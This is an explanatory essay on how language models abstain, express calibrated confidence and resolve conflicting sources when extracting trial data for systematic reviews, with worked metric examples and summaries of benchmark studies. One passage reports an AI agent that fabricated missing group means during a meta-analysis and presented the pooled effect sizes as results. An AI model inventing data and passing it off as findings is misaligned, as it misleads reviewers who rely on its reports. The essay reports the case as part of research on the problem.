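# Abstention and calibrated uncertainty in language models that extract evidence from conflicting sources

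## What evidence extraction, abstention and calibration are

Evidence extraction means reading a source, such as a journal article or a regulatory file, and recording a specified value or finding in a table, where each cell is called a field. Extraction is a routine part of systematic reviews, in which researchers gather the studies on a question by a fixed method and combine the results where they can. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, call extraction a necessary step before reviewers can assess the risk of bias in individual studies or synthesise their findings. Reviews of treatments usually have fields for the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome.

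Reviewers have mostly filled these tables by hand. Schmidt and colleagues maintain a survey of software for the task, and their latest update covers 117 publications, only 30 of which used full texts. Language models first appeared in that update. They made automated extraction more accessible, but the papers that used them tended to report performance less completely than earlier work, and their results were harder to reproduce.

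For each field, a model either gives a value or abstains. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and treats it as a spectrum that also includes replies that set out conflicting conclusions or express doubt. The grounds it lists for abstaining include a question that the available text cannot answer, conflicting knowledge, and low confidence in the model's own output. An abstention in a table is most useful with its reason attached, because a missing number and a disputed number call for different follow-up. When the model gives a value, it may also give a confidence, which is a number for how likely the value is to be right. Calibration is how closely those confidences match the accuracy that people find when they check the values.

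### One field and the states it can be in

One invented example is used throughout. Reviewers want to fill the field "deaths at 90 days, adult treatment group" for a trial of a new drug. The trial's entry in a public registry lists 12 deaths among 100 adults. The journal article lists 14 among 100. A conference abstract on the trial doesn't give the number of deaths. A separate trial tested the same drug in children.

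Depending on which of these sources the reviewers hold, the field can be in one of five states:

- Reported: a source gives the value itself. With only the registry entry to hand, the value is 12 of 100.
- Derivable by calculation: no source gives the count, but other figures fix it. If the article's authors had written that 86 of 100 adults were alive at day 90 and that they had lost track of nobody, the count would be 14.
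- Not reported: the sources on this trial neither give the value nor allow anyone to work it out. This is the position with the conference abstract alone.
- In conflict: sources on the same trial give incompatible values, here 12 and 14.
- Answered only indirectly: the only evidence concerns a different population, exposure, comparison or outcome. Reviewers who had nothing but the trial in children would be here.

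A field's state therefore depends on the set of sources, and it can change when someone finds another document. It also depends on knowing which documents describe the same trial. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane network's handbook on writing health reviews, treats the study rather than the report as the unit of interest. The registry entry, the article and the abstract are three reports of one study. The trial in children is a different study, so its death count cannot contradict the adult trial's.

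In an apparent conflict, sources seem to disagree but differ in population, time point, definition or setting. For example, if the registry count stopped at day 60, then 12 and 14 are answers to different questions and both may be right. The conflict is real if the two figures are answers to the same question and cannot both be true.

Deriving figures can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues note that reviewers can often calculate how many patients did and did not have an event from group sizes and percentages, and Cochrane requires its reviewers to use such data. But reported percentages are rounded, so a death rate of 14% means 14 deaths in a group of 100 and anywhere from 34 to 36 in a group of 250. The chapter recommends recording the figure as the study reported it and converting it in a separate step, which lets a checker redo the conversion.

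### Why "not reported" is a finding

An empty cell could mean that the extractor searched the document and found nothing, overlooked the number, or never reached that row. Li and colleagues therefore advise against form questions that an extractor can leave blank, and recommend explicit options for "not applicable", "not reported" and "cannot tell". They also warn that a trial report with no mention of adverse events does not show that none occurred; it is usually safest to assume that the investigators did not report them. The conference abstract in the example does not mention deaths, so entering 0 would wrongly record that it reported none, which is about the most favourable result the drug could have.

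In *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, Strikić and Pranić (2026) applied this rule to 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs. They counted deaths as zero only where a source explicitly gave zero, and recorded silence as an omission. All 68 entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, had information on deaths. According to the study's tables, 54 of the matching journal articles did and 14 omitted it, though the abstract gives 11 omissions. Explicit zeros appeared in 21 registry entries and 12 articles. A system that read only the articles and wrote 0 wherever it found no deaths would have combined the articles that reported zero deaths with those that omitted the information.

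Reviewers can also follow up on a "not reported" entry by writing to the investigators or looking for signs that they measured the outcome but left it out of the report, which may point to selective publication.

Language models have particular difficulty leaving a field blank, because a table with a fixed slot for every field leads them to supply a value for each one. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a paper on extraction from documents, attributes this problem to "completion pressure". It describes a system that prompts a model once for the value of a named field and once for a list of any relevant values in the document. The first prompt produces an answer whether or not the document clearly has one. If that answer is missing from the list, the system lowers its confidence in that value.

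*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on 100 research tasks, describes an agent that filled in missing data during a meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. The tool it used to fetch one source reported that the means and standard deviations were in image-based tables it could not read. The agent then wrote code that filled in group means from scraps of description and an assumed baseline weight, pooled them, and presented effect sizes with confidence intervals. Fabrication of this kind was rare in the evaluation, and the evaluators considered this case borderline because some of the inputs were genuine and the agent had labelled the step a "reconstruction". The correct entry was "cannot tell", since the study had apparently reported the numbers and the software had failed to read them.

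### Three uncertainties that are easily confused

Doubt about the figure 14 can mean that someone may have copied it wrongly. The number might belong to the control group, for example, or to day 28. Anyone can settle this by checking the article. People often make such mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an older study that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews. *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on extraction from business documents, calls for one confidence in the value and another in the evidence for it, meaning the place on the page that the system marks as its source. A model may correctly return 14 but mark the row for day 28, and a checker who looks there will reject a right answer.

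Doubt can also concern whether the sources agree. In the example, 12 and 14 are both copied correctly from their sources, so rereading will not reconcile them. Such disagreement seems to be common in reports of harms. Strikić and Pranić say that 59% of trials had discrepant reporting of deaths, though they give that figure in their discussion and do not break it down in their tables. In cancer trials, *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* found that the registry and the publication gave different numbers of deaths from adverse events for all 4 trials with data in both. The registry also differed from the clinical study report, the long document that a company submits to regulators, in 12 of 13 trials. These samples are small and include only trials for which two sources had a number to compare.

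Evaluators who confuse these two questions can misjudge a model. A test needs a reference standard, the human-made extraction against which evaluators score the system. If they use a registry instead because its data are already structured, a model that correctly copied 14 from the article will be marked wrong when the registry lists 12. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) reports a related problem from comparing model extractions with ClinicalTrials.gov. In some fields, many of the models' values had no counterpart in the registry, but the models scored well in those fields when the registry did hold a value. The paper infers that the mismatches came mainly from gaps in the registry rather than from values the models invented. This inference is plausible but indirect, and only checking each value against its article could confirm it.

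The studies may also not be good enough to support a conclusion. Suppose every source agreed on 14 deaths. A single trial with 100 treated adults might still provide little evidence about whether the drug saves lives, particularly if patients knew which treatment they were getting or many dropped out. Reviewers express this judgement as the certainty of evidence, a grade for a whole body of studies. This differs from a model's confidence in its own output. A model can be 99% sure, and right, that the article contains the number 14 even if the evidence about the drug is very weak.

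Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that when a system retrieves documents, a single confidence score may not show whether the doubt lies in the answer or in a disagreement between sources. A field with a confidence of 0.6 could need a second look at the page, a note that two sources differ, or neither.

### Measuring calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if, among all values the system gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every p the system uses, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model extracts 100 values and assigns each value one of three confidence scores, and a reviewer checks them all.

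| Confidence | Values | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The model is overconfident in every group, and most so where its confidence is highest. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the values: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.115. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Real scores rarely fall on just three levels, so evaluators first sort them into bins. Lin and colleagues caution that the result depends on the number of bins and their boundaries, sometimes enough to change which method scores best. A bin that mixes overconfident and underconfident values can show no gap.

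The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, calculated without bins, so 0 is perfect. A right value at 0.95 confidence adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The three groups contribute 9.125, 6.6 and 5.0, for a total of 20.725 and a score of 0.207. More than two fifths of that total comes from the ten errors at 0.95.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right value has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The table has 72 right values and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs. The right value has higher confidence in 909 pairs and the two tie in 688, so the AUROC is (909 + 344) / 2,016, or 0.62, whereas random confidence scores would average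 0.5.

Calibration alone is not very useful. A hypothetical second model that gets the same 72 values right but assigns a confidence of 0.72 to all 100 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.202, slightly better than the first model's. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its scores would not help a reviewer with time to check 20 values choose which 20. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which answers are more likely to be correct.

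The opposite fault is easier to repair. Relabelling the first model's three levels as 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55 would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.193, but the AUROC would stay at 0.62 because the order would not change. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) lists as a limitation of AUROC that it may not reflect calibration. In practice, the new labels have to come from a separate set of checked values that resembles the material people will use the system on. Taking them from the same 100 values, as here, makes the relabelling look better than it is.

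When a system may abstain, coverage is the share of fields it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.90, the model in the table answers only the first group, with 50% coverage, 80% accuracy and 20% selective risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to about 24%. Answering every field raises selective risk to 28%. Compared with answering every field, the 0.90 threshold withholds 32 correct values and avoids 18 wrong ones. A user who took the figure 0.95 literally would expect a 5% error rate in the first group, where the actual rate is 20%.

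*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) uses the same pair of measures for single fields. The system either accepts a value or sends it to a person for review, and the aim is to accept as many values as possible while keeping the error rate among them under a chosen limit. The paper reports that on CORD, a collection of receipts, only 49.0% of the fields Claude Sonnet 5 filled were correct, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.845. It was much less accurate than the model in the invented table but much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Receipts are far simpler documents than trial reports.

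None of these measures shows whether the system was right to leave a particular field empty. Wen and colleagues define two more measures for this. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted. If a system leaves 25 fields empty and the sources lack a value for 20 of them, its abstention precision is 80%. Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system abstained. In their formula, they count wrong answers to answerable questions among those cases, so every wrong value is a missed abstention.

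### Where the confidence number comes from

Developers usually obtain the number in one of four ways. One is to use token probabilities. A model generates text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each, and a developer with access to these probabilities can combine them into a score for the whole value. This needs no extra model calls, but the score measures confidence in a particular string of characters. In the example, "14", "14/100" and "fourteen" mean the same thing, so a model that divides its probability among them will get a lower score than it should.

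Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked. It works with any commercial model, even one that does not expose token probabilities, and takes little extra computation. Lin and colleagues report that models are often systematically overconfident and tend to give high, round numbers. The wording of the prompt also affects the result.

For P(True), the developer shows the model the question and the answer it proposed, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". This also requires access to token probabilities. The advantage is that the developer asks about the answer's correctness rather than its phrasing.

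Agreement among repeated runs measures confidence by asking a model the same question several times and taking the share of runs that return the most common answer. If seven of ten runs return 14 and three return 12, the confidence is 0.7. More runs take more compute, and agreement is reliable only to the extent that the runs are independent. If a model misreads the same table row every time, it will return the same wrong value with a confidence of 1.0. *Beyond Logprobs* raises a similar objection to using repetition to test values produced under completion pressure, so its system compares answers from two differently constructed prompts.

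Such a score does not show why the runs disagree. A seven-to-three split could mean that the model has trouble reading one document, or that it reads two documents well but varies in which one's value it returns. The score can also miss the conflict entirely. If the model is given only the journal article, all ten runs may return 14, for a confidence of 1.0, even though the registry reports 12.

### Four views of what the system should do

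Some people favour resolution, where the system chooses 12 or 14 by a stated rule so that the table holds one usable value. Others favour a reliability threshold, where the system answers only if its expected error rate is below a set limit and otherwise abstains. A third group wants separate reporting, with both figures in the table, each with its source, and the trial in children marked as indirect. A fourth wants human checking, where a person confirms the values, or at least the doubtful and important ones, before anyone relies on them. Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact: whether models leave a field empty when the value is missing, whether their confidence tracks correctness when sources conflict, whether instructions can make them more or less cautious, whether they judge weak and indirect evidence as expert reviewers do, and how well people handle the uncertain results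 a system passes to them.

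## The case for resolving conflicting sources into one answer

Most fields in an extraction table exist because a later step needs a number. *AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers convert each trial into event counts and group sizes before entering it in their pooling software. A value of "12 or 14" cannot be entered as a count. A doctor choosing a dose also has to settle on one figure. If the table gives two, someone will later pick one, possibly without the documents and often without recording why. People who favour resolution argue that a system that has just read every source is better placed to choose, provided it follows a rule that others can see.

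Many conflicts also have a right answer. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 international units and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800. Someone who wants the current recommendation does not need the older one. In the running example, a fixed group of 100 adults had one true number of deaths by day 90. If the registry lists 12 because the investigators posted it before the last reports came in, a table that presents 12 and 14 as equally credible is less accurate than one that gives 14.

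### Rules for choosing

Most of the systems in this section use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. In basic RAG, the model receives all the retrieved documents in one prompt, and nobody can see how it chooses between conflicting passages. Resolution methods make this choice in a separate step.

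The simplest rule is to take the most recent source. This works for guidelines, where a new edition replaces the old one, but it fails when a recent document, such as a 2026 review, repeats an outdated figure from a registry.

Another rule ranks sources by reliability. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its source. A news story with a similarity of 0.85 and a weight of 0.5 would score 0.43, below a registry entry with a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 0.9, which would score 0.72.

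Majority rules count how many sources support each answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) weights each source's vote by its estimated reliability. If three news stories give 14 and the registry gives 12, a plain majority picks 14. With weights of 0.2 for each story and 0.9 for the registry, 12 wins by 0.9 to 0.6. Good weights are hard to find because estimating reliability typically requires people to check facts by hand.

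Adding sources does not always help. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, had five models judge claims using evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed, Google or all three merged. On Averitec, a set of contested social and political claims, merging raised the accuracy of the largest Llama model from 0.444 with Google alone to 0.574. On LIAR, a set of political claims, merging lowered the same model's accuracy from 0.415 to 0.320, and the other four models also did worse. PubMed holds biomedical abstracts, so much of the evidence it added for the political claims was probably irrelevant.

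### Debate between model instances

In a fourth approach, several copies of a model argue over the documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, MADAM-RAG, and a benchmark, RAMDocs, that tests whether a system discards false answers while keeping several true ones.

RAMDocs has 500 questions, each about a name shared by more than one person or thing. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth, for example, has two right answers: 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Each question has one to three right answers, and one to three documents support each answer, so a right answer can be outnumbered. Each question also comes with up to two documents that give a plausible wrong answer, such as 1998, in place of the right one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. The average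 question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a right answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The other copies then read this summary and may keep or revise their answers. The process ends when no copy changes its answer or after three rounds. Because each copy reads only one document, three documents about the basketball player cannot affect the first-round answer drawn from the one about the professor.

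The percentages of RAMDocs questions answered correctly were:

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG, an earlier method, groups the documents and the model's recalled knowledge by agreement, then answers from the most reliable group. Its results on two other benchmarks show the danger of always resolving conflicts into one answer. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 34.0% on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and some documents are false, compared with 21.0% for the single prompt. On AmbigDocs, where questions have several right answers, it scored 15.0%, compared with 51.5% for the single prompt. MADAM-RAG beat both methods on both benchmarks.

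MADAM-RAG has only a modest advantage on RAMDocs. For Llama, the gain over a single prompt was 1.8 percentage points, or nine questions in 500. Three rounds over five or six documents also take about 20 model calls instead of one. False documents remained a serious problem. On 200 questions with two right answers, each backed by one document, the researchers added one to three documents that supported the same wrong answer. Performance fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG, and MADAM-RAG declined too, though it stayed ahead. The models tested are well behind current ones, which would probably score higher. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for a different task, locating and repairing contradictions among the snippets.

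RAMDocs may also be easier than evidence extraction because a model may be able to resolve some of its conflicts from memory. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection to benchmarks whose conflicts come from altered public facts or ambiguous names. The low scores without documents show that memory alone cannot produce the full set of answers in RAMDocs, but a model that remembers when the basketball player was born can still dismiss 1998. It is unlikely to remember how many adults died in a little-known trial.

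In a follow-up, *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) found that errors can arise before any answers are merged. They adapted RAMDocs into 300 questions with Chinese and English evidence. Their system extracts an answer from each document, groups matching answers by a fixed rule, and lists the alternatives if more than one group remains. It scored 97%, but the wording was so regular that a program using simple text patterns scored 100%. When the researchers removed stock phrases such as "the answer is" from 100 of the questions, their system's score fell to 30%, while a single prompt scored 65%. When they supplied the correct answer for each document and left the later steps unchanged, the score was 100%, so the errors came from extraction. They tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

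### Matching the rule to the conflict

ConflictRAG handles conflicts differently depending on why the sources disagree. It first compares documents in pairs, using a small classifier for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. If the sources disagree because the answer has changed over time, the system favours the newest one and notes the change. If they differ in opinion, it presents every view. It selects a single source only when factual claims contradict each other. To do this, a model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and the criteria on which the documents differ most get the most weight. On 200 factual conflicts, the selected source matched the human choice 82.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when all five criteria had equal weight.

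Wang, Li and colleagues tested ConflictRAG with GPT-4o-mini on three question sets. ConflictQA pairs what a model recalls with evidence against it, AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions, and NQ-Conflict has 500 questions, most of them with contradictions that GPT-4o inserted. ConflictRAG answered 68.9% of questions correctly on ConflictQA, 65.8% on AmbigQA and 71.4% on NQ-Conflict, between 5 and 6 percentage points more than the best competing method on each. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 85% of a sample.

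*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) keeps disagreement as a number that determines whether the system answers. For each document, a small model assigns weights to the candidate answers and to ignorance, and these weights add up to 1. Suppose the model assigns 0.8 to 12 for the registry entry, 0.8 to 14 for the article, and 0.2 to ignorance for each. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives 0.64 for the contradictory combination, 0.16 for each answer and 0.04 for ignorance in both.

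Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine such figures, drops the contradictory share of 0.64 and rescales the rest. That leaves 0.44 for each answer and 0.11 for ignorance, so the combined result has less recorded uncertainty than either source had alone, even though the sources contradict each other. EvidentialRAG instead moves 60% of the contradictory share into uncertainty, giving 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The system answers directly if uncertainty is below 0.35, explains the disagreement between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or above. At 0.42, it would report both figures.

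The same calculation is sensitive to copied figures and document order. If a press release that copies the article's 14 comes third, uncertainty falls to 0.22 and the system answers 14 outright, even though nobody has recounted the deaths. If the two documents with 14 come first and the registry last, uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports the disagreement. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all retrieved passages as equally reliable observations.

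EvidentialRAG was tested with Llama 3 models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web evidence. On the questions with ambiguous evidence, 34.8% of its responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, the best of the three alternatives. Its "conflict resolution rate" rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, but that measure counts responses that acknowledge the disagreement and avoid committing to one side. These results therefore only partly support resolving conflicting sources into one answer, since much of the gain comes from declining to do so.

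### Statistical pooling

Meta-analysis is the most principled way to merge results, because its formula is public and its output includes a measure of disagreement. But it applies to separate studies, not to conflicting reports of the same trial. If a registry gives a count of 12 and an article gives 14 for the same trial, averaging them would produce 13, a count that neither source reports, even though the trial had only one true count.

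Suppose two equally precise trials of a drug give risk ratios for death of 0.5 and 2.0, meaning the drug halved the risk in one trial and doubled it in the other. Each has a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale, so their 95% intervals are 0.34 to 0.74 and 1.35 to 2.96, which do not overlap.

The logarithms of the two trials' ratios are −0.693 and 0.693. Each trial's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, or 1 / 0.04 = 25. The weights are equal, so the average logarithm is 0 and the pooled ratio is 1.0. Analysts measure the disagreement by adding up the weighted squared distances from the average, which gives Q = 25 × 0.693² + 25 × 0.693² = 24.0. With two trials, chance alone would produce a Q of about 1. I² is the share of Q above that amount, (24.0 − 1) / 24.0, or about 96%.

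A fixed-effect analysis assumes that both trials estimate one true effect. Its standard error is 1 / √50 = 0.14 and its 95% interval is 0.76 to 1.32, which would look like fair evidence that the drug does little. A random-effects analysis assumes that true effects vary between trials, with variance τ², and estimates their average. Here τ² is (24.0 − 1) / 25 = 0.92. Adding each trial's own variance of 0.04 gives 0.96. The variance of the average is half that, so the standard error is √0.48 = 0.69 and the 95% interval is about 0.26 to 3.9.

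The pooled ratio of 1.0 describes neither trial and lies outside both trials' intervals. The random-effects result reflects the uncertainty through its wide interval, which allows for anything from a large benefit to a large harm. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats τ² as known although it was estimated from only two trials. A table that recorded only the 1.0 would misreport two strong and opposite results as a finding of no effect.

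Language models can now do the extraction that precedes this step. Pronesti and colleagues' system, AutoForest, extracts the counts or means from PDF trial reports and pools them using whichever of the two analyses the user selects. It displays I² and τ² with the result. On 32 plots from Cochrane reviews, its extraction was about 83% accurate before anyone edited it, so some of the pooled inputs would have been wrong even if the formula was correct.

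### Preferences that nobody specified

The main objection to resolution is that models favour some kinds of source, whether or not they are told to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or thing. Both details were plausible, and the models could not have memorised either. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. They presented every pair in both orders, because document order also influences models.

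All the models favoured information with a source over information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and both above private individuals and social media users. Many reviewers would accept that order, but repetition could reverse it. When the same table from one social media user appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's version, even though the second copy added no evidence. When the researchers instead showed the table once and named two agreeing users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's version. Repeated text influenced them more than the number of sources behind it. In evidence extraction, an abstract, an article and a press release may all repeat the same count.

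The researchers also offered the models a third option, "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right response. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the sources were named. Only two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, gave it more than 50%, each in only one of the two conditions. The models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and had to choose an option without reasoning first, so newer systems that reason at length may behave differently.

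Source preferences persist in newer models that run their own searches. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They examined pairs in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements and the model selected exactly one of the two. At the median, models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from a disfavoured website, but 2% of the time when the websites were reversed. Choosing a search result differs from settling a disputed number, but if the system never selects a paper, the table will not include that paper's values.

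### Stated weights and the remaining test

Defenders of resolution can reply that hidden preferences are a reason to state openly how sources are weighted. A review team could decide in advance that registry figures take precedence for deaths, apply the rule to every trial, and keep the rejected values in a separate column. Anyone who disagrees can reverse the rule and see what changes. If 20 of 100 patients died in the control group of the example trial, the registry's 12 gives a risk ratio of 0.60 and the article's 14 gives 0.70. A reader can judge whether that difference matters, which would be impossible if the model had silently picked one figure.

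This reply is persuasive when the rule operates outside the model, such as when software multiplies a score by a published weight. It is weaker for ConflictRAG, where a model scores authority and the other criteria, so an unstated preference could affect the scores. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that simple prompts often failed to override such preferences, so asking a model to ignore them is not enough. However, Schuster and colleagues reduced one small model's response to repetition by up to 79% by training it further and instructing it to consider credibility.

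Even with stated weights, a system must still decide when to apply them. A rule that correctly picks the newer vitamin D guideline would be wrong for two sound trials in different populations, or for two reports that only the investigators can reconcile. The case for resolution therefore depends on whether a system can tell conflicts with a discoverable right answer from those without one. ConflictRAG's classifier correctly named the type of conflict for 74.3% of document pairs in NQ-Conflict and 65.7% in AmbigQA, where the ambiguity was natural. EvidentialRAG withheld a definite answer in 68.3% of the cases where the evidence did not support one. Both results come from general factual questions, not from trial reports or regulatory files.

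## The case for answering only above a set level of reliability

Any rule for choosing between sources will sometimes produce a value that nobody has good reason to believe. People who favour a reliability threshold would rather leave those fields empty. The review team decides in advance how much error it can accept, and the system gives a value only if it is likely enough to be right. A reviewer who sees an empty field can look for the number, but may not think to check a wrong number because it looks the same as a right one.

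### The break-even probability

How reliable a value must be before a model should give it depends on how harmful a mistake would be. C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970, for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose a correct value earns 1 point, a wrong value loses L points and an empty field scores 0. If a value has probability p of being correct, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is above 0 when p > L/(1 + L). If t is this break-even probability, then L = t/(1 − t).

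With t = 0.75, a wrong value loses 3 points. A value with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average, so the system should answer. At 70%, the average is −0.20 points, so the system should abstain.

Fields in the same table can need very different thresholds. A reader can correct a wrong publication year from the reference list, so a penalty of 1 might be fair, which puts the threshold at 0.5. A regulator might base a safety limit on the lowest dose known to have killed someone. If the penalty for a wrong value there is 99, the threshold is 0.99. A system that is 90% sure of both values should fill in the year and leave the dose blank. Using a single penalty for each field is still a simplification, because recording a fatal dose as too high is more dangerous than recording it as too low.

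Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, and a model's confidence may be a poor estimate of it. The invented model introduced earlier gave 50 values at 0.95 confidence, of which 40 were right, and 30 values at 0.80, of which 21 were right. If each right value earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 3, the first group scores 40 − 30 = 10 and the second scores 21 − 27 = −6. A team that took the confidences literally would set the threshold at 0.75, release both groups and score 4, whereas releasing only the first group would have scored 10.

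### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an abstention always scores 0, while a guess with any chance of being right scores more than 0 on average. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess. The researchers looked at ten evaluations that popular leaderboards use and found that only one gave even a little credit for expressing uncertainty.

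On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Their proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The question might say that an error costs 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. A model can then guess when guessing is free and hold back when it is costly. Kalai and colleagues tested how this changes the incentive to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The scores on SimpleQA were:

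| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: one answer | Accuracy, no rule stated: with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1: one answer | Stated penalty of 1: with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy grading but raised it when the graders stated a penalty for errors. Most of that reversal came from the penalty itself, since the safeguard also raised scores when the graders deducted a point for errors without telling the models. Without the safeguard, telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

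Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to everyday use. But a review team writes its own prompts and can state a threshold for every field. SimpleQA also tests recall of facts from memory, whereas an extraction model is given the document. Extraction tests that count the share of fields matching a reference standard create a similar incentive to guess rather than leave a field blank, except where the standard's entry is "not reported" and a blank earns credit.

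OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of this research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid inventing answers by abstaining.

### Setting the threshold from checked fields

A stated penalty leaves the decision to the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, take the decision away from it and set the threshold from examples that people have checked. For evidence extraction, their method works as follows:

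1. Reviewers run the system on a set of n fields and mark each value right or wrong. These calibration fields must be separate from any that the developers used to build the system.
2. They choose a confidence score, such as agreement among repeated runs. It does not have to be calibrated, because the method uses only the order of the scores.
3. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong values that the system would release and divide by n, the number of all fields, including those it would leave empty.
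4. They choose the loosest threshold at which n/(n + 1) × error rate + 1/(n + 1) is no higher than the target.

With 200 checked fields and a target of 5%, the condition is (200/201) × error rate + 1/201 ≤ 0.05. If the system releases k wrong values, the error rate is k/200 and the left side becomes (k + 1)/201. Nine wrong values meet the condition, at 10/201 or 4.98%, but ten exceed it, at 11/201 or 5.47%. The reviewers therefore lower the threshold as far as they can without releasing more than 9 wrong values.

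The correction allows for the next field, which nobody has checked. If that field is of the same kind as the 200 others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 201, so its chance of being a released error is the number of released errors among all 201, divided by 201. The extra 1 comes from counting the unchecked field as an error, which is the worst case. The argument also requires that tightening the threshold never adds a released error, which holds here because a stricter threshold only removes values.

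A strict error target requires many checked fields. If the target for the fatal-dose field is 1%, a threshold can pass with at most one released error among 200 checked fields. With fewer than 99 checked fields, no threshold can pass, even if every value was right, because 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 1%, where n is the number of checked fields.

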